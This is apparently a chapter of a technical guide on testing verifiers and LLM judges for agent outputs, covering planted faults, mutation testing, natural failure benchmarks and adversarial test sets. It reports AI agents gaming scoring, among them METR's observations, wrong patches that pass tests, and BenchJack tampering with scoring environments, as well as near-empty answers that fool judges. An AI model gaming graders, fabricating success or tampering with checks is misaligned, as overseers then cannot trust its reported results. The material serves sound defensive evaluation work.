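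The tester first lists the failure modes, the specific ways a candidate can be wrong. For each mode, the tester copies several correct candidates and plants the failure in each copy, changing nothing else. The verifier then judges each original and each copy several times. Repetition shows whether the verifier misses a failure occasionally or every time. A majority vote over several runs might fix occasional misses, but more runs won't help with a failure the verifier always misses.

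For each failure mode, the tester reports two rates. The detection rate is the share of planted failures that the verifier rejects, which equals one minus its false positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of clean originals that it rejects, which is its false negative rate.

### Why each failure needs a clean original

A detection rate means little without the matching false alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, then a program changed one step and reran the altered sequence so that the environment's responses matched the change. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

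Four of the faults leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, a refund without the eligibility check ends with the same message as a proper refund. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect these faults. Yet a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given only those two texts, flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault. It flagged the clean originals just as often. Because it rejected 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, it seemed best at detecting the faults that occur only in refund requests. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate on the clean originals of the same failures.

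For this judge, paired discrimination was zero on all four faults. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 clean ones, a paired discrimination of 1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a 99% detection rate across all six faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

Even a detection rate for a single failure mode can be misleading if the planted examples are too alike. One of the six faults adds a false promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The step-checking judge caught the sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 appearances. The measured detection rate for false promises would have been 100% if only the voucher sentence had been planted, and about 2% if it had been left out.

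### What a surviving mutant shows

Software testers have planted faults for half a century, under the name mutation testing. They make small changes to a working program and run its tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If all of them pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share killed:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that really are faulty

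To test a verifier, the tester mutates correct candidates and counts how many the verifier rejects. In their audit, Yin and colleagues instead mutated the official verifiers to find out whether the test cases would expose the changes.

A mutant may pass every test because the tests never run the altered code, because they run it but don't check the result, or because the alteration is harmless. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in tests of computer hardware. They inserted 564 bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, and ran tests that compare the design's output with a reference model. In 68 cases, the tests exercised the bug and it changed the design's behaviour, but every test passed. A language model then compared the recorded signals with the written specification. For 41 of the 68,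 this led to a formal check that fails on the buggy design and provably holds for the original, which confirms that the tests had missed a real violation.

When a language-model judge misses a failure, the remedy depends on whether the judge lacked the evidence or didn't use it. Mohammadi varied the evidence and the instruction separately. When the judge saw only the agent's reply, telling it to check each step didn't help it find faults outside the reply. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it caught all 100 refunds made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Telling it to check each step instead raised that to all 50.

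Harmless mutants must be excluded from the count, but no general method can identify all of them. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) leaves them in because they are usually a negligible share of program mutants. That assumption is unsafe for agent tasks, since at least a quarter of the candidates that Zhang and colleagues damaged on Terminal-Bench were still correct. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) takes the mutants that pass the original tests and runs a larger set of tests on them. If the larger set rejects one of these survivors, the original tests have a real gap. Where no stronger tests exist, a person has to check the survivors.

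In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to language-model judges that compare a diagram of a system's concepts with a written description of the system. They made 547 faulty diagrams, or mutants, using 11 kinds of planted defect, such as a missing class or a reversed relationship. Three models, each run with two prompts, had to list the faults in each diagram. A mutant counted as killed only if a listed fault resembled a description of the planted one. This is stricter than requiring a rejection, because a judge can reject a faulty candidate for an unrelated reason.

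The judges killed 82.4% of the mutants overall, but only 62.3% of those with a missing attribute and 97.8% of those with an attribute from an unrelated subject. Adding more easy mutants would have raised the overall score without making the judges any better. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting easy mutants separately, as a check of basic ability.

People also reviewed the faults that the judges reported in ten unmodified diagrams. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex had caught the planted fault in almost the same share of mutants, 86.6% and 87.1%. But only 35.5% of the faults that GPT-5 mini reported in the unmodified diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge that lists many faults is more likely to name the planted one by chance, so the mutation score alone did not reveal this large difference in quality.

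### Which failures to plant

A mutation score covers only the failures that someone thought to plant. One way to make those failures more realistic is to derive them from outputs that have already gone wrong. *Mubric* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares a preferred response with a worse one, over many such pairs, and names the defects in the worse one. The method then groups recurring defects and turns each group into an instruction for planting that defect in other responses.

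A tester can also check an existing list of error types against natural errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which tests judges of models' reasoning about security flaws in code, does this with 3,000 records. Three language models labelled the errors they found, and every recurring type fitted one of eight classes that the planted errors already covered. This is good evidence that the list has no obvious gaps, but the check would miss any type of error that all three models overlook. The models also disagreed about how common each type was, so their labels are a poor guide to how many of each to plant.

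### Testing every criterion of a rubric

When a judge works from a fixed rubric, researchers can plant a separate failure for each criterion. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build financial models from scratch. Fixed rules grade 20 of the rubric's 129 criteria, and a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109. One criterion forbids typing a number such as a tax rate directly into a formula.

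For each of the 109 criteria, Poeltl and colleagues adapted an expert's solution to make one example that clearly met the criterion and one that violated it. The violation had to be unambiguous but not trivial to spot. The judge graded all 218 examples three times, giving 654 verdicts. It missed the violation in 11 of the 327 verdicts on violating examples (3.4%) and wrongly flagged one in 1 of the 327 verdicts on clean examples (0.31%). If acceptance counts as the positive verdict, 3.4% is the judge's false positive rate and 0.31% is its false negative rate. Poeltl and colleagues use these two names the other way round.

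The judge was right in all three runs on 207 examples and in at least two runs on 217, so its 12 wrong verdicts were two on one example and one on each of ten others. A majority vote over the three runs would have been right on every example but one, and the judge did not fail every time on any criterion. However, each criterion had only one planted violation. As with the voucher sentence, a different violation of the same criterion might have been much harder to detect.

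### High detection with precision measured elsewhere

The best models now detect almost every planted error in some test sets. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study how well language models find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. They want to check 1,000 such papers that AI wrote for their project, far too many to review by hand. Their benchmark uses a codebook of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects).

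On papers with a single planted error, the first reasoning models detected around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months after those models were released, the best models detected five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The lowest price of detecting half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when they chose it. The newer model can't be assumed to have the same precision, because it might find more errors partly by reporting more of everything. Mohammadi's Llama judge also detected 99% of planted faults. Nothing suggests that Codex 5.6 Sol flags papers indiscriminately, but only its own false alarm rate or precision could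 rule that out.

Detection also fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters a great deal for someone who wants a complete list of corrections. It may matter less for a selector that rejects any paper with a serious error, because finding one is enough. For example, a verifier that finds each of two errors with probability 0.8, independently of the other, finds at least one of them 96% of the time.

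### Removing the property the verifier should judge

A verifier can also fail by ignoring part of what it is supposed to judge. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found such a fault in the software company Uniphore's platform for automatically improving AI agents. Before the platform fine-tunes a model, a language-model judge scores the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1, and a low score stops the training. A judge that scores candidates for a task could fail in the same way.

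Each training set is built from a few starting tasks. The judge had instructions to reward sets with many different starting tasks and penalise sets in which a few dominated. Its input included the share of examples that came from the most common task. Wang and Qi ran the judge ten times at each of four shares, from 33% to 83%, with three starting tasks and everything else fixed. The judge returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs.

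They call this silent gate collapse, because the judge kept returning plausible scores and reported no error. With six starting tasks, the same judge's average score did fall, from 0.94 to 0.37, as one task came to dominate. Across 37 combinations of judge model, prompt and other settings, 9 gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, the one the platform used. But 33 of the 37 combinations used that model, so the count alone doesn't show that the model caused the failure. The better evidence is that both larger models changed their scores on inputs where the small one didn't.

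To expose this fault, a tester can delete the property from the judge's input and check whether the score changes. Wang and Qi removed every mention of imbalance, and the judge again returned 0.250. They advise removing the property completely, not replacing it with a neutral value, so that the input is the same whatever the true value was. The test took 40 calls and needs no reference labels. For a judge of code patches, a tester could remove the test results, and if the scores stay the same, the judge isn't using them.

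A changed score shows only that the property has some effect, which could be in the wrong direction or much too small. Showing that the judge gives worse candidates lower scores still requires planted pairs. Wang and Qi recommend repeating the deletion test whenever the model, prompt or request format changes. They also recommend checking that technical settings take effect, because their company's gateway had been dropping the required output format from requests without warning.

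The fix replaced the general instruction with a numerical rule that capped the score at 0.10 if more than half of the examples came from one task. The judge's scores stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, on inputs it had never scored that low with the original wording. The published averages are also about 0.10 where the largest share is given as 50%. Unless the 50% is rounded down, the judge applied the cap where it shouldn't have, so a tester should also try inputs where the largest share is just below half.

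### Failures that agents make on their own

Planted failures are usually single changes to otherwise good work. To learn how agents fail without intervention, Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs of software engineering, terminal and scientific tasks. From these they built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people marked the first mistake of each failed run. A step counts as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. Two annotators examined each run, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether it contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the mistake. A third annotator settled disagreements where possible, and the researchers discarded the few runs left unresolved.

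Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into a codebook of 88 failure types, of which 78 occurred. The most common family, faulty actions such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the mistakes. Only 35% of those were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier problems. Faulty reasoning was much more often the origin of a failure. A tester who planted failures in proportion to these counts would therefore plant too many symptoms and too few causes. The families are also more reliable than the types, since two models that classified the same mistakes had a kappa of 0.66 on the family and only 0.30 on the type.

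Natural failures are also harder to trace to a single mistake than planted ones. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. About 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. A planted fault can't represent those runs, and a benchmark based on finding the first mistake also leaves them out.

Rahman and colleagues gave the benchmark to six language models, all older than today's strongest. The best located the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of failed Terminal-Bench runs. On the science runs, which average only 10 steps, the best reached 63.2%. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small verifier, Scout, on the same kind of labels, and it did better than the large models.

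Locating a mistake is harder than detecting one, so these figures aren't comparable with the detection rates on MBABench-2.0 or CRED. A judge can correctly reject a run and still name the wrong step. GPT-5.5, for instance, found the exact step in 21.9% of failed SWE-bench runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. A selector that rejects whole runs only needs to detect mistakes. The table shows how well two of the judges detected and located them. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

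| Runs | Judge | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% | 25% |
| BixBench (science) | GPT-5.5 | 79% | 11% | 63% |
| BixBench (science) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0% | 39% |

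A judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, depends partly on how many runs failed. Three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench runs in the benchmark had failed, compared with half of the SWE-bench runs. A judge that flagged every run would therefore have scored 85.7% on Terminal-Bench and 67.5% on SWE-bench, despite raising a false alarm on every correct run. The best actual scores were only slightly higher, at 88.2% and 69.9%. Four of the six judges did better than flagging every run on Terminal-Bench, but only GPT-5.5 did on SWE-bench. This suggests that failures were not much easier to detect on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, although Rahman and colleagues conclude from the best F1 scores that they were. The judges separated failed from correct runs much more clearly on the short science tasks.

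A judge can be good at locating mistakes but bad at telling faulty runs from clean ones. Mohammadi's Llama judge named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, but it also flagged every clean run. Location accuracy doesn't measure these false alarms because it is calculated only on failed runs.

### Why a verifier needs both kinds of test

Two of the studies each tested a single judge on both planted and natural failures, and both judges missed more of the natural ones. Poeltl and colleagues had experts grade 12 workbooks built by agents, which involved 1,152 decisions about individual criteria. The judge missed 11.1% of the violations in these workbooks, compared with 3.4% of the planted violations. It also wrongly flagged 1.82% of the satisfied criteria, compared with 0.31% in the test with planted violations. The published rates imply that the workbooks contained about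 220 violations, of which the judge missed about 25. Some of the difference may come from mistakes or disputable judgements in the expert labels, whereas the planted violations were unambiguous by design.

If a workbook had to satisfy all 109 criteria and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would reject a perfect workbook 29% of the time at the planted false alarm rate and 86% of the time at the higher natural rate. Poeltl and colleagues therefore tolerate a few violations at each level of importance, so that a perfect workbook passes about 95% of the time at the natural rate. They acknowledge that this also lets through some workbooks with real violations.

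Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 support requests, and a rule-based check found 13 failures, all of them runs that stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then done nothing more except send a reply that read as if the matter were resolved. The planted early stops had all ended with a holding message, which is easier to recognise. Thirteen failures is a small sample, and the judge may have been more lenient because it was the same model as the agent. Still, the seven misses were a form of early stopping that the planted set didn't contain.

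Planted pairs can show whether a verifier detects a particular failure and whether that failure caused the rejection. They can also cover harmful failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of real runs. Rahman and colleagues found runs that passed their task's tests after deleting data that couldn't be recovered. A random sample might contain no such runs, and any it did contain would be labelled correct if the labels came from those tests.

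Planted pairs can't show how often each failure occurs, so they don't give the false positive rate that determines the quality of the chosen output. If each wrong candidate has one failure mode, that rate is

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₖFₖ

Here w is the share of the generator's wrong candidates with a given failure mode, and the F with the same number is the verifier's false positive rate for that mode. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of candidates with a wrong value, 10% of those with a missing step and 60% of those with an invented claim. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a false positive rate of 24%. If the generator's wrong candidates are 70% wrong values, 25% missing steps and 5% invented claims, the rate is 6.9%. For another generator, with shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, the rate is 38%.

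The tester can estimate these shares only from natural failures, which also provide a check on the planted set. If the weighted planted rates predict 6.9% but the verifier accepts 15% of the generator's actual failures, the planted failures were too easy or the list is missing a failure mode. Reading the wrongly accepted candidates usually shows which explanation is right, and each candidate can become a new planted pair. In Mohammadi's case, the tester would take a completed run, end it after the order lookup, and add a reply that sounds like a resolution. Once the developer has used those cases to improve the verifier, they need new runs to measure its natural error rate again.

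## Attacks a verifier must reject and valid alternatives it must accept

A verifier can catch every failure on a tester's list and still accept a wrong candidate that exploits a weakness in its checks. Testers look for such weaknesses with an adversarial test set, which contains wrong candidates chosen because the verifier is likely to accept them, whereas planted ordinary failures imitate mistakes that agents often make. A verifier could pass an adversarial test by rejecting nearly everything, so testers also need valid variants, which are correct candidates that differ from the reference solution in form or method.

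Agents sometimes attack a verifier without being told to. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR observed two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gaming the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

### Four kinds of wrong candidate

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that sorts customer records by date, and the verifier runs the function on three lists.

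| Kind | What the candidate does | What the verifier needs to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Sorts correctly unless two records share a date | A list with a shared date |
| Exploited gap in a check | Returns the right order for the three test lists only | Lists the candidate could not anticipate |
| Fabricated sign of success | Leaves the function broken and adds a report that it works | Evidence the verifier collects itself |
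| Interference with the check | Alters the test environment so that failures count as passes | A checking process the candidate cannot alter |

Extra tests help against near misses and exploited gaps but not against interference, because a candidate that controls the reported results passes any number of tests. Yin and colleagues count near misses as ordinary errors and the other three kinds as attacks.

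### Wrong patches that pass the tests

The first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that an attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. A later version corrects this figure, but Gupta and Joshi report the original one.

Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan gave the model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and told it not to submit that fix. At least one patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%). Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix with at most trivial differences in wording, and excluding those tasks left 11 of 49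 (22.4%).

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch behaved differently from the reference | Tasks where it differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. Every row used the same tests, so an attack rate depends on the attacker as much as the verifier. The middle column probably overstates the number of wrong patches, because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid fix. For Sonnet 4, counting only the patches that a reader judged to be attacks gives 16.3%. The tasks came from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, so none of these rates describes the whole benchmark.

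When Sonnet 5.5 wrote attacks without seeing the reference fix, 31% of the attacks that passed matched that fix. The shortest patch that passes the tests is sometimes the correct one, so a tester who counts every pass as a successful attack will blame the verifier for accepting correct work.

Some newer benchmarks were harder to attack. Sonnet 5.5 had one attempt per task without seeing the tests and, in most cases, one attempt with them. It found a wrong patch that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark. It succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both times after reading the verifier. More attempts might have succeeded on more tasks.

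Attacks can also miss weaknesses that simpler tests expose. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 official verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it accepted a table whose other results were missing. The attacks had found none of these five faults, because the attacker was looking for shortcuts to passing and had no reason to corrupt a correct answer.

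### Scoring systems that candidates can alter

A wrong patch has to exploit a gap in a particular task's tests, but interference with the scoring system can work on every task at once. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs the coding agent Claude Code to search a benchmark's scoring system for flaws and write an exploit. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to an agent during a test.

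It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored under 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. Zhang and colleagues cite scores of 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported 100% on six of eight benchmarks, 73% on OSWorld and about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants.

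On the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues mention, the official verifier ran its tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and it accepted the results. Even flawless tests could not have prevented this tampering. But the scores don't show how often ordinary agents cheat. BenchJack found 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or a whole benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw is enough to raise the score on every task.

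A selector has the same weakness if it runs its tests in the environment where the agent worked. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the verifier runs in a separate environment that receives only the task's outputs. An attack then has to use those outputs or exploit how the verifier checks them. Separation protects less when the output is a patch, because the tests still have to run the candidate's code.

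### Judges that accept nearly empty answers

Language-model judges can fail on much cruder inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. They used ten responses that contained no answer, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that might open a solution. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

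| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Results varied by question. On a set of open-ended questions, o1 accepted one of the stock phrases 10.8% of the time. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and neither majority voting nor asking the judge to reason first was a reliable defence.

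All these models are old and judged short answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current model would judge an agent's run. The test is still worth repeating, because an agent that crashes may leave an empty output, which then becomes a candidate. In one training run described in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), 200 of a judge's 216 false positives were empty answers. A selector can use a simple rule to remove empty outputs before they reach the judge.

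### VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench to test verifiers against both attacks and valid variants. An agent gets the instruction and environment it would get if it had to do the task, but not the reference solution or test cases. It has up to 90 minutes to write a program that judges candidates. Yin and colleagues then run the program on 4,993 hidden candidates across 222 tasks. Of these tasks, 95 require the right function calls, 80 require the right interaction or final state, for example in a bank's database, and 47 require code fixes.

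| Group | Cases | Correct verdict | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Accept | One per task |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Accept | 840 changes of presentation, 504 different methods or routes |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Reject | Unfinished work, missing parts, near misses, harmful side effects |
| Attacks | 798 | Reject | Mostly exploited gaps, fabricated signs of success and interference |

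The main score is normalized balanced accuracy, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 100. Both rates are averages over tasks, so a task with many candidates counts no more than one with few. A missing verdict gets no credit, so a verifier that never runs scores −100.

All 19 models wrote verifiers in the same harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The table shows seven of them.

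| Model | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 14.2 |
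| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong candidates than at accepting correct ones, with true negative rates of 79.2% to 96.3% across the 19 models and true positive rates of 21.1% to 70.2%. The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the best of all 36 model-harness combinations, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when it moved to Codex. Each model wrote its verifiers only once per harness, so the order of models with similar scores could easily change in a second run.

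### Rejecting attacks by rejecting everything

A verifier can accept few attacks because it also rejects correct work. On the code tasks, the verifiers from 17 of the 19 models accepted 0.0% of the attacks, but those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. GPT-5.1 was one of the 17, and its verifiers also accepted none of the correct patches.

Some verifiers reject every candidate for their task, which explains much of the apparent resistance to attacks. These same verifiers account for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections.

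In the GPT-6-astra batch described earlier, 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything in one setting. In that setting, the full set accepted 64.0% of correct candidates, rejected 95.0% of wrong ones and accepted 7.3% of attacks. Since the 75 accepted nothing, the other 147 must have accepted about 97% of their correct candidates, rejected about 92% of the wrong ones and accepted about 11% of the attacks. So the typical verifier in this batch was either very good or useless. The 11% is a better guide to the danger from attacks than the 7.3%, because a verifier that accepts nothing can't choose an output.

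Running each verifier on one correct candidate would expose the useless ones but miss some narrower faults, since 23 verifiers in the batch accepted some of their correct candidates and rejected others. Finding those faults requires testing the verifiers on valid variants. When no correct candidate is available, a long series of rejections is a warning that the verifier may be at fault.

### How a banking verifier came to reject every correct run

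One task in VerifierBench asks an agent to submit a credit-card application for a bank customer and record a closure reason. The bank's rules allow the agent to look up the customer's past disputes with a read-only query. GPT-6-astra, working in Claude Code, wrote the verifier.

The verifier rejected any run that used an operation outside an allowlist, to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. The model left the dispute query off the allowlist, even though it was in the public list of tools. All nine correct candidates for the task contained the query. The verifier classed it as an unsupported change and rejected all nine without checking what they had done to the records.

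The model had tried to test the verifier by giving it a run that the model had written and believed to be correct. The verifier rejected the run because it could not replay it, not because of the allowlist. The model could run commands in the bank's environment only 20 times while writing the verifier, and it had used them all. It acknowledged that its test was incomplete and submitted the verifier anyway.

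A larger budget would not have been enough. The model made the same assumption in its test run as in its allowlist and left the dispute query out of both, so even a successful replay would not have revealed the omission. Wrong runs couldn't have revealed it either, because the verifier would have rejected them whether or not the allowlist was right. The model needed a correct run that used an operation it had no particular reason to expect. It could have found one by going through the public list of tools and adding each harmless query to the run in turn.

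Yin and colleagues traced false rejections in 16 verifiers to unjustified checks like this one. In eight of them, the model never saw its verifier accept a correct run. In the other eight, the model did see a correct run accepted, but tested only examples that the faulty check happened to allow. One of these eight judged fixes to Django, a web framework, and rejected any patch that edited a file with one of several banned names. The ban seems to have been meant to stop patches from interfering with the tests, but ordinary source files also use one of the names, and all four correct patches edited such a file. The model's own test patch edited a different file, so it passed.

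Another verifier for the same task protected only the test files and allowed changes to the rest of the code. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones. This narrower defence was therefore enough in these cases, but ten wrong patches are too few to show that it would stop every attack.

### Stronger tests can reject valid alternatives

Developers who find that a test suite accepts wrong patches usually add tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified and re-ran patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. None of these patches came from an attacker instructed to fool the tests.

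The 19.8% figure is only as reliable as the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, which would have rejected some valid patches.

A difference in behaviour from the reference is weak evidence that a patch is wrong, even when the difference concerns the issue itself. Rajan ran 873 patches from a training dataset, all of which had passed their tests, and found that 169 gave a different result from the reference on an input the issue described. A language model judged 60 of the 169 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in ordering or formatting, and 15 followed the issue more closely than the reference did. No person checked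 these labels, and a second model judged 88 of the 169 wrong, so the split is uncertain. But a verifier that required identical behaviour would probably reject many good patches.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) tests whether test suites accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of suites written by language models did both. The benchmarks' official tests determine which patches are labeled correct, so a suite would lose credit for catching an error those tests missed.

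A developer can check each new test by running it on the reference fix and on the wrong patch it targets. Asking a language model to judge the test is a poor substitute. In Rajan's experiments, a language model endorsed 61 new tests that could be checked by running them. Only 31 worked, while 14 rejected the reference fix and 16 accepted the wrong patch. A test that passes this check may still reject other valid fixes, so the developer should also run it on patches that solve the problem in different ways.

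### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set tests every verifier on the same wrong candidates, which allows fair comparisons and shows whether an old weakness has returned. An adaptive attacker studies a particular verifier, tries candidates against it and changes them based on the results. A developer who has repaired every weakness that the fixed set exposes needs an adaptive attacker to find out whether others remain.

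Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws that BenchJack had exploited. The original exploits then almost never worked, but when BenchJack searched again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because the patches blocked particular exploits but still let candidates influence the scoring.

On four better-isolated benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still succeed on those two. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tested whether repairs also stop other attackers, using 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and repairer. The repairs lowered the success rate of exploits found by people by only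 11 percentage points. They worked much better against attacks from agents, because the loop could fix only what its own attacker discovered.

Results can be stronger when the attacker can read the verifier's code and attacks again after every repair, as in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Rajan reports that this process cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacks against Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. A judge separates real attacks from legitimate solutions, which keeps the repairer from changing the verifier to reject correct work.

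Language-model judges show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges on 20,000 truncated answers labelled wrong, and the new judges accepted almost none of the ten nearly empty responses. The training data did not include those responses, so the judges had not simply memorized them. But the ten responses were a fixed set, whereas *AdvJudge-Zero* hardened other judges against attacks found by a search and then searched for new ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the new attacks still fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

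An attack rate means little unless the tester also states which model attacked, what it could see, how many attempts it had and whether it searched for new attacks after the verifier was last repaired. The attacker should have at least as much access as the agents whose work the verifier will judge. If those agents can read the verifier's code but the attacker can't, the test will make the verifier look safer than it is.

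### Best-of-N as a search for false positives

Drawing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is a mild form of attack, even with honest agents, because it favors candidates that the judge mistakenly scores too high. Suppose one candidate in 200 is wrong but has some feature, such as an unusually confident summary, that makes the judge score it above every correct candidate. A selector that draws one candidate returns one of these 0.5% of the time. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one has the feature, and so that one of them wins, is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or 7.7%. With 100 candidates, it is 39%.

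This is the same effect that limits accuracy as N grows, explained earlier using the ROC curve. It is strongest on tasks where every candidate is wrong, because best-of-N then returns the one the verifier rates highest.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is a mild search for the verifier's weaknesses, because the generator doesn't learn from the scores. If only one candidate in a million would trigger a weakness, best-of-16 will seldom find it, but an adaptive attacker can construct that candidate directly. Attack success rates can therefore overstate the risk from ordinary sampling, while the error rate on randomly chosen wrong candidates understates it. The search becomes adaptive if the agent can see the verifier's scores and revise its work until they rise.

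To test for the errors that best-of-N selection will expose, a tester can sample many ordinary candidates for tasks with trusted labels, rank them by the verifier's score, and read the wrong ones near the top. The verifier is likely to accept these, so they form an adversarial test set without an attacker, and they are the failures most likely to reach a user. After any change to the verifier, the tester needs new candidates because different mistakes may then score highest.

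## How many labelled cases a claimed error rate needs, and when it carries over

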